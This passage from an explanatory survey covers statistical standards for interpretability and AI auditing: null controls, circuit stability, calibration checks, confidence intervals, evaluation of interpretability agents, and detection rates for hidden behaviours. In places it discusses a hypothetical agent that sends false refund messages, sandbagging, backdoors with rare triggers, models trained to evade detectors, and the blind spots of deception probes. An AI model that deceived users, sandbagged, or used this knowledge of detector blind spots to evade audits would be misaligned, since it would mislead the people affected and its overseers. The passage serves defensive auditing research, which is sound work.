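For a whole circuit, researchers can instead use the sufficiency test, in which they replace all activations outside the circuit. This is a harder test than recovery, because in a patched run the rest of the model keeps working normally. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports the *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the replacement changes the output.

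Both scores measure *fidelity*, or how well the explanation accounts for what the model does. To judge even a high score such as 0.85, a reader needs to know what an untrained network would score, whether a different circuit would do equally well, and how much the score would change with other prompts.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scan with standard methods. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In 1,000 tests at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look significant by chance.

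*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error in BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance.

A correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own vector. A sentence's average activation therefore still carries information about its words, and a word like "terrible" indicates the sentiment. The probe detects real information in the input that does not depend on BERT's training.

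A *null control* guards against this mistake. Researchers apply their whole method to a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for, such as the same network with random weights, and see what score it gets. If they do this with B random networks, and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks reach the trained network's score, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for p below 0.05 if none of them reaches that score.

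*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | All layers better | Only the middle layers better |
| Location of named places, from Pythia-160M | All layers better | The final layers better |

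In the first row, the words alone give an accuracy similar to the probe's, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT has computed anything about sentiment. This doesn't prove that BERT ignores sentiment. For the third task, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained vectors for each word. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers explained more, but much of the location information was already in the vectors for the names.

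Each null control tests something different. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters, and randomizing only the layers tests whether they add anything to the word vectors. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the model. Some of these controls take at most one extra run of the model, so the computation required is a weak reason to omit them.

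Causal methods can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which methods that match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm also found matches in random networks. A circuit's fidelity therefore needs the same comparison as a probe's accuracy.

### When several explanations fit equally well

The paper mainly argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the model it has to answer, what form it may take (such as a circuit or a linear probe) and how they measure its errors. They would then report its remaining error and uncertainty, and test it against alternatives. This approach also lets them ask whether the explanation is what statisticians call *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence singles it out.

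The paper's minimal example fits the refund agent. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, become active when a payment fails, and the agent sends its false message if either is active. Researchers test each possible circuit by switching off the heads outside it. They also force one head on, even when the payment has gone through. If the circuit is correct, forcing on a head outside it should have no effect.

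| Circuit | Matches the agent on ordinary inputs | Matches when A is forced on | Matches when B is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | No | No | No |
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits have perfect fidelity on ordinary inputs, and testing more such inputs cannot distinguish between them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. If a developer chose A and disabled it, the agent would still send false messages.

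Forcing the heads on breaks the tie, and only the circuit with both heads passes every test. The researchers could design these tests because they had built the example. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one arbitrarily.

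Some interpretability researchers hold that a network really implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others. Its standards are meant for testing claims, not for exploratory work that only suggests what to test.

### Circuits that change with the data and settings

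Even if one circuit is correct, an estimate of it from a limited set of prompts may be far off. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every connection between components, called an edge, on many prompts. They keep the edges with the highest average scores, subject to rules about the circuit's size. Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes separate runs of the model, so most researchers use *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the slope of the model's output with respect to that activation.

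Méloux and colleagues measured how much these scores vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but if many edges have similar averages, a small change is enough to move some of them across the cutoff.

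To see the effect on whole circuits, the researchers used *bootstrap resampling*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They then used each dataset to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. They also tried new sets of similar prompts and paraphrases. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

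| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets of similar prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

At an index of 0.561, two 25-edge circuits would share about 18 edges. Reusing the same prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, so each search has less varied data. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks.

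Changing the settings had a larger effect. The researchers compared seven versions of the procedure on the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying how they estimated the scores, averaged them or replaced activations. In one task, the model completes a year so that it is later than a year given in the prompt. The circuit closest to the others had 28 edges, and another version of the procedure found a circuit of 10 edges. The two shared only 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20, so there was no reason to choose one over the other based on fidelity.

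The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the task with Mary and John, where a circuit of 9 edges shared only one edge with the typical circuit, which had 6. This result is less informative because none of the seven circuits for that task explained the behavior well. Each gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

The size of the corruption matters too. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word vectors, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. A circuit found at one noise level is therefore a result about that level.

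Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and their own bootstrap average is well below that. They also ask researchers to vary the settings and disclose when a circuit appears only under some of them.

Their results come from three simple language tasks, small models and one family of circuit-finding methods. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the important edges stay the same and only minor ones change. Instability also does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, since better estimates or more data might reduce it.

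### Measuring instruments that fail without warning

A control can also show that the measurement doesn't work. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six cases from a research program on what leads language models to refuse requests. In each case, a faulty measurement returned a plausible number instead of an error.

Reblitz-Richardson examined whether OLMo-3-7B-Instruct draws on its representation of morality when it decides to refuse, representing moral content by three directions in the model's activations that span a three-dimensional subspace. The *projection* of any other direction is the fraction of its length that lies in this subspace, from 0 to 1. A low projection for the refusal direction would naturally suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's moral representation.

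As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured the projections of moral directions that he had left out when constructing the subspace. These should have been high, but they were only 0.40 to 0.47 at the token just before the model's reply, where its decision to refuse can be read. The 95th percentile for random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations was 0.557. The measurement could not distinguish a moral direction from a random one at this token, so a low projection for refusal could not show that moral content was absent.

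The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated their effective number with the *participation ratio*,

(Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th of their principal axes. If k axes have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. Here it was 14.7, in a model whose activations have thousands of dimensions. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions has on average 3 ÷ 14.7 of its squared length in a three-dimensional subspace, so its projection is typically about √(3 ÷ 14.7), or 0.45. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as a typical random direction. At the tokens of the request itself, where activations vary in more directions, the positive control worked.

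For the same reason, the blue team in the sandbagging game ignored Oak's probes, which had failed a positive control. Both tests should be reported as uninformative rather than negative.

In another case, Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much each part of the same model contributes to the refusal direction. The contributions should add up to the total that the model writes to the residual stream, but they added up to 3.05 times that total. His automatic check missed this because it only rejected sums below 0.90 times the total.

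The calculation had left out a step in OLMo 3, which rescales the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Llama and Qwen models rescale the input to each block instead, so the original calculation works for them. Including the missing step brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLP blocks' share of the contributions from 23% to 38%, so the original error could have led to a wrong conclusion about which parts matter. Reblitz-Richardson now requires the ratio to be between 0.90 and 1.10.

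All this evidence comes from one author's research program. It covers four models, and he established each failure on only one or two of them. Nobody has measured how often other researchers' instruments fail in these ways, but both checks take so little effort that they are worth running anyway.

### Confidence intervals for interventions

Once the instrument works, researchers still have to decide how many interventions to run. Asiaee proposes that they first state the distribution of inputs that the claim covers and the distribution of interventions they will draw from. Fidelity is then the average score over both distributions, and the experiment estimates it from a sample.

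How well an explanation scores can depend on the interventions used to test it. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test the simplified network, he replaced some of those units' values on one image with their values on another, made the same replacement in the original network, and checked whether both networks gave the same answer. When he replaced each unit's value with a probability of 10%, the best simplified network agreed with the original in 99% of trials. When he raised the probability to 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A report that gave only the first figure would mislead a reader who expected the explanation to hold under larger changes.

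Suppose researchers decide in advance to run n independent trials, each with a score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sample average differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an accepted error probability δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

ε = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n).

With 100 trials and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is √(3.689 ÷ 200), or about 0.14, so a measured fidelity of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from 0.71 to 0.99. Reducing ε to 0.05 takes 738 trials. If each trial is either a match or a mismatch, an exact binomial calculation gives a narrower interval, from about 0.76 to 0.91.

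Searching for the best component widens the interval again. If researchers test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and report the one with the highest score, they can keep the overall error probability at 5% by dividing it among the heads, a correction that was missing from the salmon analysis. With 100 trials per head, the half-width becomes 0.21.

These intervals are also invalid if researchers look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, because each look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with 95% probability, however often someone looks. A simple version allows an error probability of

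δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

after the n-th trial and uses δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula. The values of 1/n² add up to π²/6, so all the error probabilities together add up to δ. After 100 trials the half-width is about 0.26 instead of 0.14, which is the price of being allowed to stop at any time.

A version that needs fewer trials uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.7, for example, a gambler starts with $1 and bets before each trial on whether the score will be above or below 0.7. If the average really is 0.7, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researchers therefore reject 0.7 if the wealth reaches $20. The values they haven't rejected form the interval. When scores vary little, the gambler's wealth grows quickly if the tested value is wrong, so the interval shrinks faster than the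 one from Hoeffding's formula.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the sentence with Mary and John. A circuit of 13 heads had an estimated recovery of 0.972. The betting version took 102 trials to establish that its recovery was at least 0.90, while the simple version took 1,875. But a circuit of 3 heads had an estimated recovery of 0.964 and passed the same threshold after 110 trials. Both estimates are precise, but the intervals don't show which circuit is the better explanation.

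Researchers may also want to focus on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would normally bias the average downward, so Asiaee multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution and divides by the probability with which the researchers chose it. In his tests, this method helped find failures but was slower at confirming high fidelity.

Asiaee says his method is for estimating the score, not for testing whether it captures the right mechanism. In the refund example, the circuit with only head A would have a fidelity of 1 on ordinary inputs, and more trials would only narrow its interval.

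### Checking automated interpretability research

AI agents now run many of these experiments, and researchers need a way to evaluate the agents' conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) evaluated an agent by checking whether it reproduced published results. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.1, a list of the components in each of six published circuits. The agent designed experiments, including activation patching, and described what each component does. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

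The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses, but the comparison had several flaws. One was that the published descriptions were not always right, so an agent could lose points for an accurate answer. For example, one paper had labeled a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When the agent's experiments didn't support this label, the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

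Claude had also memorized at least one of the answers. When asked about the circuit for sentences like the one with Mary and John, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. During the evaluation, it never mentioned recognizing the task and its answers were imperfect, so the scores alone would not have revealed the memorization.

To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. The agent may still have recognized the pattern, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

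The evaluation also did not reward good experiments. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one step did about as well as the agent.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They used the size of the change as the distance between two heads and checked whether heads an agent had grouped together were closer to each other than to the rest. Random groupings, the null control, scored worst on all five tasks, and the human experts' groupings scored well above them. On one task, however, the measure was essentially unrelated to agreement with the experts. It also evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

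In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks research by reading a study's report, running its code and working through a checklist that includes statistical significance. They applied it to 30 interpretability studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Over 90% failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims. The problems included weak statistical significance, unreliable effect sizes and conclusions drawn from too few results.

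These rates don't mean that 90% of the findings are wrong. Many failures were software errors, which the AI researchers often fixed later in the same study. The scoring was also strict, because the checking agent ran three times and a failure in any run counted. An occasional error by the agent could therefore cause a sound study to fail.

Some failures affected the results. In one study, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. The checking agent got 0.72, and the figures differed because the original analysis had used only some of the examples. The circuit was better than reported, but readers could not have known that the reported figure came from a subset.

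The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, a detection rate of 77% if the reviewers were right. It also raised 51 problems that they had not. Some of these could be false alarms, although the reviewers rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one reviewer. When the agent could not run the code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

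## Recording blind spots and estimating what was never found

The agent that checked interpretability studies missed 20 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found. If those 20 had something in common, a description of it would help the agent's next user more than the overall 77% detection rate. Neither the description nor the rate would cover problems that both the agent and the reviewers missed.

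### What to write down about a blind spot

A usable record of a blind spot states the condition under which the method fails, in terms a user can check before relying on a result. The warning that a probe "may miss subtle deception" is of little use to a developer because it doesn't show which replies are affected. The record also gives the direction of the error (a miss, a false alarm or a wrong value), its size, and the evidence for it. It describes a sign that would reveal the failure in use, and states whether someone has tested for the failure or only suspects it. It includes the versions of the method and the model, since an update to either can change the error rates.

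One well-understood case comes from *saliency methods*, which score each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. Integrated gradients, a popular saliency method, compares the input with a "baseline" input that is supposed to carry no information, such as an all-black image. The importance of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to pixel i,

where xᵢ is the pixel's value in the image, bᵢ is its value in the baseline, and the average runs over a gradual change from the baseline to the image. If a pixel is black in both, the first factor is zero and so is the pixel's importance, even if the model relies on it heavily. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, point out that black pixels on an X-ray can indicate a fracture. A record of this blind spot might look like this:

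| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline |
| Condition | The pixels that matter are black, as in some fractures on X-rays |
| Direction and size | Importance is too low, and exactly zero for a fully black pixel |
| Evidence | Follows from the formula |
| Revealing sign | The fracture gains importance when the baseline is gray |
| Status | Certain for the score, only suspected for its effect on diagnoses |

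A gray baseline has the same problem with gray pixels, so changing the baseline moves the blind spot instead of removing it. Comparing two baselines is safer because no pixel can match both.

Most blind spots don't follow from a formula, and someone has to measure them. Researchers already have measurements for several methods that read language models:

- Deception probes can score denials of hazardous knowledge below honest answers ("Turning probe scores into alarms with a known error rate").
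- Natural language autoencoders can invent details that barely affect the reconstruction ("How sure a description of a model's activations is").
- Sparse autoencoders tend to leave out rare features ("Whether sparse autoencoders recover the features that are there").
- A measure of moral content failed at the token just before a model's reply ("Controls and error bars for circuits and causal claims").

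A collection of such records should also list the conditions under which testers looked for a failure and found none. Otherwise, a method that nobody has tested would look the most reliable, because it has no recorded failures.

### Existing forms for reporting a method's limits

Researchers have designed several forms for documenting explanation methods and medical tests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists 36 properties of an explanation method, covering its function, operation, usability, safety and validation. The property closest to a record of blind spots is "caveats and assumptions", where a developer might note that a method has only been validated on texts of up to 100 tokens. Another property covers sources of uncertainty, such as low confidence in the prediction being explained.

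Sokol and Flach's example is LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior on similar inputs. Other researchers had found its explanations unstable. Sokol and Flach argue that a list of requirements could have prevented some of LIME's problems, but this is a judgment in hindsight. Their list includes stability, but developers fill in the sheets themselves and could do so without running a test. Sokol and Flach also propose keeping the sheets in a public repository where others can revise them, so a user who discovers a failure could add it.

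Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations to design a card with ten attributes. Some describe how a method works, such as whether repeated runs give the same result. Others summarize test results, such as whether the output changes when researchers randomize the model's weights. The card for integrated gradients would list the baseline as a setting that users should choose carefully, but would not include a measurement of the error it can cause.

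The researchers interviewed nine people about the cards. The eight who had used saliency methods had chosen them largely by popularity, and their needs conflicted. A biologist working with long protein sequences wanted a method that highlights only a few features, while a developer of saliency methods worried that such a method would hide features the model relies on. A single overall grade would therefore mislead some users. People found the cards useful for comparing methods, but the interviews don't show whether choosing methods this way led to fewer errors.

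The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and four of its researchers designed a card for devices that explain their output. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, include a field for specific cases in which the method fails or does poorly. The card also reports four measurements:

- *Consistency* is whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
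- *Plausibility* is agreement with an expert's explanation.
- *Fidelity* is agreement with what the model really used.
- *Usefulness* is whether the explanation helps people do the task.

They tried the first three on heatmaps for 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known location. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even though the lesion detector's accuracy stayed stable.

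Lago and colleagues suggest checking consistency, plausibility and fidelity in that order, and asking medical experts to assess usefulness only if a method passes all three. This saves the experts' time but could screen out important findings. In one of their examples, a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that reveals this has high fidelity but low plausibility. An auditor looking for hidden problems in a language model would particularly want surprising but correct explanations like this one. Lago and colleagues do recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, and they let whoever applies the framework set the passing scores.

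### What medical test reports include

The forms for explanation methods don't require a detection rate, but the rules for medical tests do. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report. They include a table of test results against true diagnoses, confidence intervals, how unclear results were handled, whether the researchers chose the threshold before seeing the data, and whether the people reading the test knew the diagnosis.

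Several STARD items apply directly to tests of interpretability methods. STARD requires studies to report the severity of disease among patients who have it, which corresponds to how strongly each planted model shows its behavior. It also requires them to report the other conditions found among patients without the disease. A study whose controls are all healthy can make a test look better than it would in a clinic, where the other patients are ill with something else. The same thing happened in the sandbagging game, where the blue team accused no benign models until the red team gave some of them distracting oddities.

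STARD has no items for how testers planted a behavior or built the clean models for comparison, because it was written for studies of patients, whose conditions researchers don't create. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists the additions in STARD-AI, a version for AI-based medical tests, as the origin of the data, annotation and evaluation on outside data. STARD-AI covers AI systems used to test patients, whereas an audit tests the AI system itself. A form for audits would also need to state whether anyone had trained the models to evade the detector, because rates measured on models without that training may not hold for models with it.

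| Form | Closest match to a blind-spot record | What it lacks for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fact sheets (Sokol and Flach) | Caveats, assumptions and sources of uncertainty | Required error rates, signs that reveal a failure |
| Saliency cards (Boggust and colleagues) | Results of sensitivity tests | Tests for descriptions of plans or beliefs |
| Medical device card (Lago and colleagues) | Cases in which the method fails | A reference answer for what a model believes |
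| STARD (Bossuyt and colleagues) | Severity, other conditions, study limitations | How testers built the models, a record that continues across studies |

Even with a good form, researchers may leave out much of what it requires. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. The fields that researchers do fill in may also not be comparable. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected evaluation metrics for explanations from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups, but found no agreement on which to use. Two cards could therefore use "fidelity" for different measurements.

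Failures are especially likely to go unreported. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that mention interpretability. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted information. The model classed 86% of the papers as using a single interpretability method. Most papers described one to three successful examples and typically didn't disclose whether any others had failed.

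### Detection curves and the 90/95 standard

A record can only include failures that someone has seen or suspected. Engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft for cracks have long had to estimate how many they miss. They use *non-destructive testing*, meaning methods that leave the part intact, such as ultrasound. They measure a method's reliability by having inspectors examine test pieces with cracks of known size.

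Koshti (2019), of NASA's Johnson Space Center, describes the simplest kind of data, in which each crack has a size and a result, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The chance of detection normally rises with size, and engineers fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

chance of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))),

where a is the length of the crack and the data determine b₀ and b₁. Suppose that b₀ is 0, b₁ is 3 and a is in millimeters. The formula then simplifies to a³ ÷ (1 + a³). The inspector finds 11% of half-millimeter cracks, 50% of 1 mm cracks, 89% of 2 mm cracks and 96% of 3 mm cracks. Detection reaches 90% at about 2.1 mm.

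The b values are estimates, so engineers add a margin for uncertainty. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* defines a₉₀/₉₅ as the crack size at which engineers are 95% confident that the chance of detection is 90%. The 90% applies only to cracks of that size, not to all cracks, and the inspector will miss more of the smaller ones.

Engineers can instead test cracks of a single size. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organization ASTM, describes a test that the aerospace industry uses to qualify inspectors. An inspector who finds all 29 independent cracks of the target size meets the 90/95 standard. The same calculation gave the 29 clean cases required for a 10% false-alarm limit. An inspector who misses one crack would need to find 45 of 46.

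The test is hard to pass. An inspector who finds 95% of such cracks has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row, and one who finds 99% has a 75% chance. A failed test is therefore not good evidence that the inspector's detection rate is below 90%.

According to AFGROW's damage-tolerance handbook, NASA has used the fixed-size test to qualify vendors, while the US Air Force prefers the whole curve because it is more useful. An auditor would probably prefer the curve too, because nobody can choose a single target size for an unknown behavior.

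Inspectors also differ from one another. Prosser (2023) presents a NASA requirement to test at least ten inspectors and calculate the crack size at which 90% of inspectors are expected to meet the 90/95 standard. The requirement also covers false alarms, with a recommended limit of 1% per inspector at 50% confidence. An inspector could meet that limit with no false alarms on 69 clean locations, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. AuditBench's main results come from a single auditing agent, so they don't show how much auditors vary.

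### What "size" could mean for a behavior

To draw a detection curve for hidden behaviors, testers need a quantity analogous to crack length. They must be able to measure it without the detector, and detection should improve as it increases.

For black-box tests, the expression rate is a reasonable choice. If a behavior appears in a share s of replies and testers read n independent replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Testers need 230 replies for a 90% chance of seeing a behavior with an expression rate of 1%, and about 2,300 if the rate is 0.1%. The formula assumes that testers recognize the behavior whenever it appears and that their prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. A backdoor breaks the second assumption because its expression rate is zero on every prompt without the trigger.

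Expression rate isn't enough for white-box methods, because models with nearly the same rate can leave traces that differ by a factor of about 20, depending on how researchers trained them ("Building test models whose hidden behavior is known"). Different methods may need different measures of size. For a sparse autoencoder, a natural one is how often a concept occurs in its training data. Researchers could already draw this curve for artificial activations, where they know the frequency of every true feature.

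Detection in metal likewise depends on a crack's location and orientation as well as its length. Testers could handle the extra factors in the same way for behaviors, by drawing a separate curve for each training method or fitting one statistical model to several factors at once. Fixed-size tests would require 1,015 models to cover five expression rates and seven training methods, with 29 independent behaviors for each combination. Fitting curves would take fewer, because each result also helps to estimate detection at neighboring expression rates. AuditBench has 14 behaviors, so even an auditor that found all of them would fall short of the 90/95 standard.

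The more serious difficulty is that the behaviors hardest to detect may not be the least harmful. In metal, a longer crack is generally both easier to find and closer to causing a break. Engineers can therefore assume that a part contains the largest crack an inspector is likely to have missed, in the worst position, and calculate how long the part will last. They can accept missing smaller cracks because those do less damage. But a model might show a preference for Italian food in half its replies and sabotage a computer system only once, on a trigger that no tester tries. A detection curve that uses expression rate as the measure of size would class the sabotage as small, despite the harm it does. Testers would need a separate estimate of how much harm a behavior of each size could do.

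### Estimating the unfound from overlap

Another way to estimate how much remains hidden is to compare the findings of two methods. Ecologists use this approach to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one method finds 12 unwanted behaviors in a model and another finds 10, with 6 behaviors on both lists. The second method found 6 of the first method's 12, which suggests that it detects about half of all behaviors. It found 10 in all, so the total should be about 20. In general,

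estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) ÷ found by both.

Together the methods found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different behaviors, which leaves an estimated 4 unfound. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the methods had 5 behaviors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 unfound. If they had 7 in common, the total would be about 17, with 2 unfound.

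The calculation assumes that finding a behavior with one method doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the model has 10 more behaviors that neither method can detect. The estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30, so 14 behaviors remain unfound rather than the estimated 4.

The estimate can also be too low when every behavior is detectable but some are harder to find. Suppose a model has 20 easy behaviors that each of two methods finds 80% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time. On average, each method finds 20 behaviors and the two have 13.6 in common, most of them easy. The estimated total is (20 × 20) ÷ 13.6, or about 29, although the true total is 40. Together the methods find 26.4 different behaviors, so the estimated number left to find is about 3, when it is actually 13.6.

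If p and q are the chances that the two methods find a given behavior, the estimate is approximately

true total × (average p × average q) ÷ (average p × average q + covariance of p and q).

The estimate is too low when both methods tend to find the same behaviors (positive covariance) and too high when each method is good at finding what the other misses (negative covariance).

False findings also make the estimate too high, because two methods are less likely to share a false finding than a real one. If 2 of the first method's 12 findings and 2 of the second's 10 were false, and none of these were shared, the corrected total would be (10 × 8) ÷ 6, or about 13 instead of 20. Auditors therefore have to confirm each finding before counting it. They also have to decide whether differently worded descriptions refer to the same behavior, since the estimate depends heavily on the number of matches.

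The study of the checking agent shows how much these assumptions matter. The human reviewers found 87 problems and the agent found 118, including 67 that the reviewers also found. The formula gives a total of about 153, so about 15 problems would remain beyond the 138 already found. If the agent's 51 extra findings were all false alarms, the estimate of unfound problems would fall to zero. If the agent and the reviewers tended to miss the same kinds of problem, the true number of unfound problems could be well above 15.

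Testers can measure this bias on models with planted behaviors, where they know the true total. If two methods together give an estimate of 15 behaviors when 20 were planted, the methods are missing some of the same behaviors. The shortfall may differ for other behaviors, and no overlap estimate can include a kind of behavior that neither method can find.

### When two methods miss the same cases

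The same assumption affects the use of several detectors together. Suppose that two methods each miss 30% of hidden behaviors, and an auditor investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, both methods miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the behaviors. But the two miss rates alone are compatible with anything from 0% to 30%:

| How the misses are related | Missed by both methods |
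|---|---|
| The methods never miss the same behavior | 0% |
| The misses are independent | 9% |
| 20% of behaviors are invisible to both, and other misses are independent | 21% |
| The methods miss exactly the same behaviors | 30% |

In the third row, each method misses the invisible 20% and one eighth of the remaining 80%, or 30% in total. Together they miss 20% + 80% × (1/8)², or about 21%. Adding the second method therefore cuts the miss rate by less than a third, but an auditor who assumed independence would expect a cut of more than two thirds.

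Zhou and colleagues measured a shared failure of this kind in models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on and off, will bind to a stretch of DNA. They applied five interpretability methods and checked whether the region each method scored as most important overlapped with the known binding site. On one model, Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap was above 50% for all five methods when the protein was CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding pattern. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, all five methods gave overlaps close to zero on most sequences.

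Zhou and colleagues chose SP1 and TBP because they bind in regions with an unusual overall mix of DNA letters, and they suspect that this background misled the methods. The model itself may have relied on the background, and a method that highlighted it would then be describing the model correctly. They also masked the highlighted positions one after another, and the predictions for these two proteins barely changed. This suggests that the methods hadn't found what drives the predictions, although the result could be similar if the model used small amounts of evidence spread over the whole sequence. In either case, all five methods fail for someone looking for the binding site.

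The methods failed together even though their scores differed. Across all the models and proteins, the average rank correlation between any two methods' scores was below 0.4. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three different kinds of method and treating disagreement as a warning. That is sensible, but their results also show that methods can disagree about most of the input and still miss the same target. An auditor therefore can't infer that two methods' misses are independent just because the methods work differently or produce different output.

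To measure how much a second method adds, testers have to run both methods on the same planted behaviors and count those that neither finds. This takes a fairly large set. If neither method finds 9 of 100 independent behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for the combined miss rate is about 4% to 16%. If neither finds 21, the interval is about 13% to 30%. These intervals overlap slightly, and they would be far wider with the 14 behaviors in AuditBench.

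Combining methods also raises the false-alarm rate. If two methods each flag 5% of clean models and their false alarms are independent, 9.75% of clean models are flagged by at least one method. Part of the improvement in detection may come from this higher rate. A fair test would compare the pair with each method alone, at a threshold loose enough that it also flags 9.75% of clean models.

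## What a clean reading adds to a safety assessment

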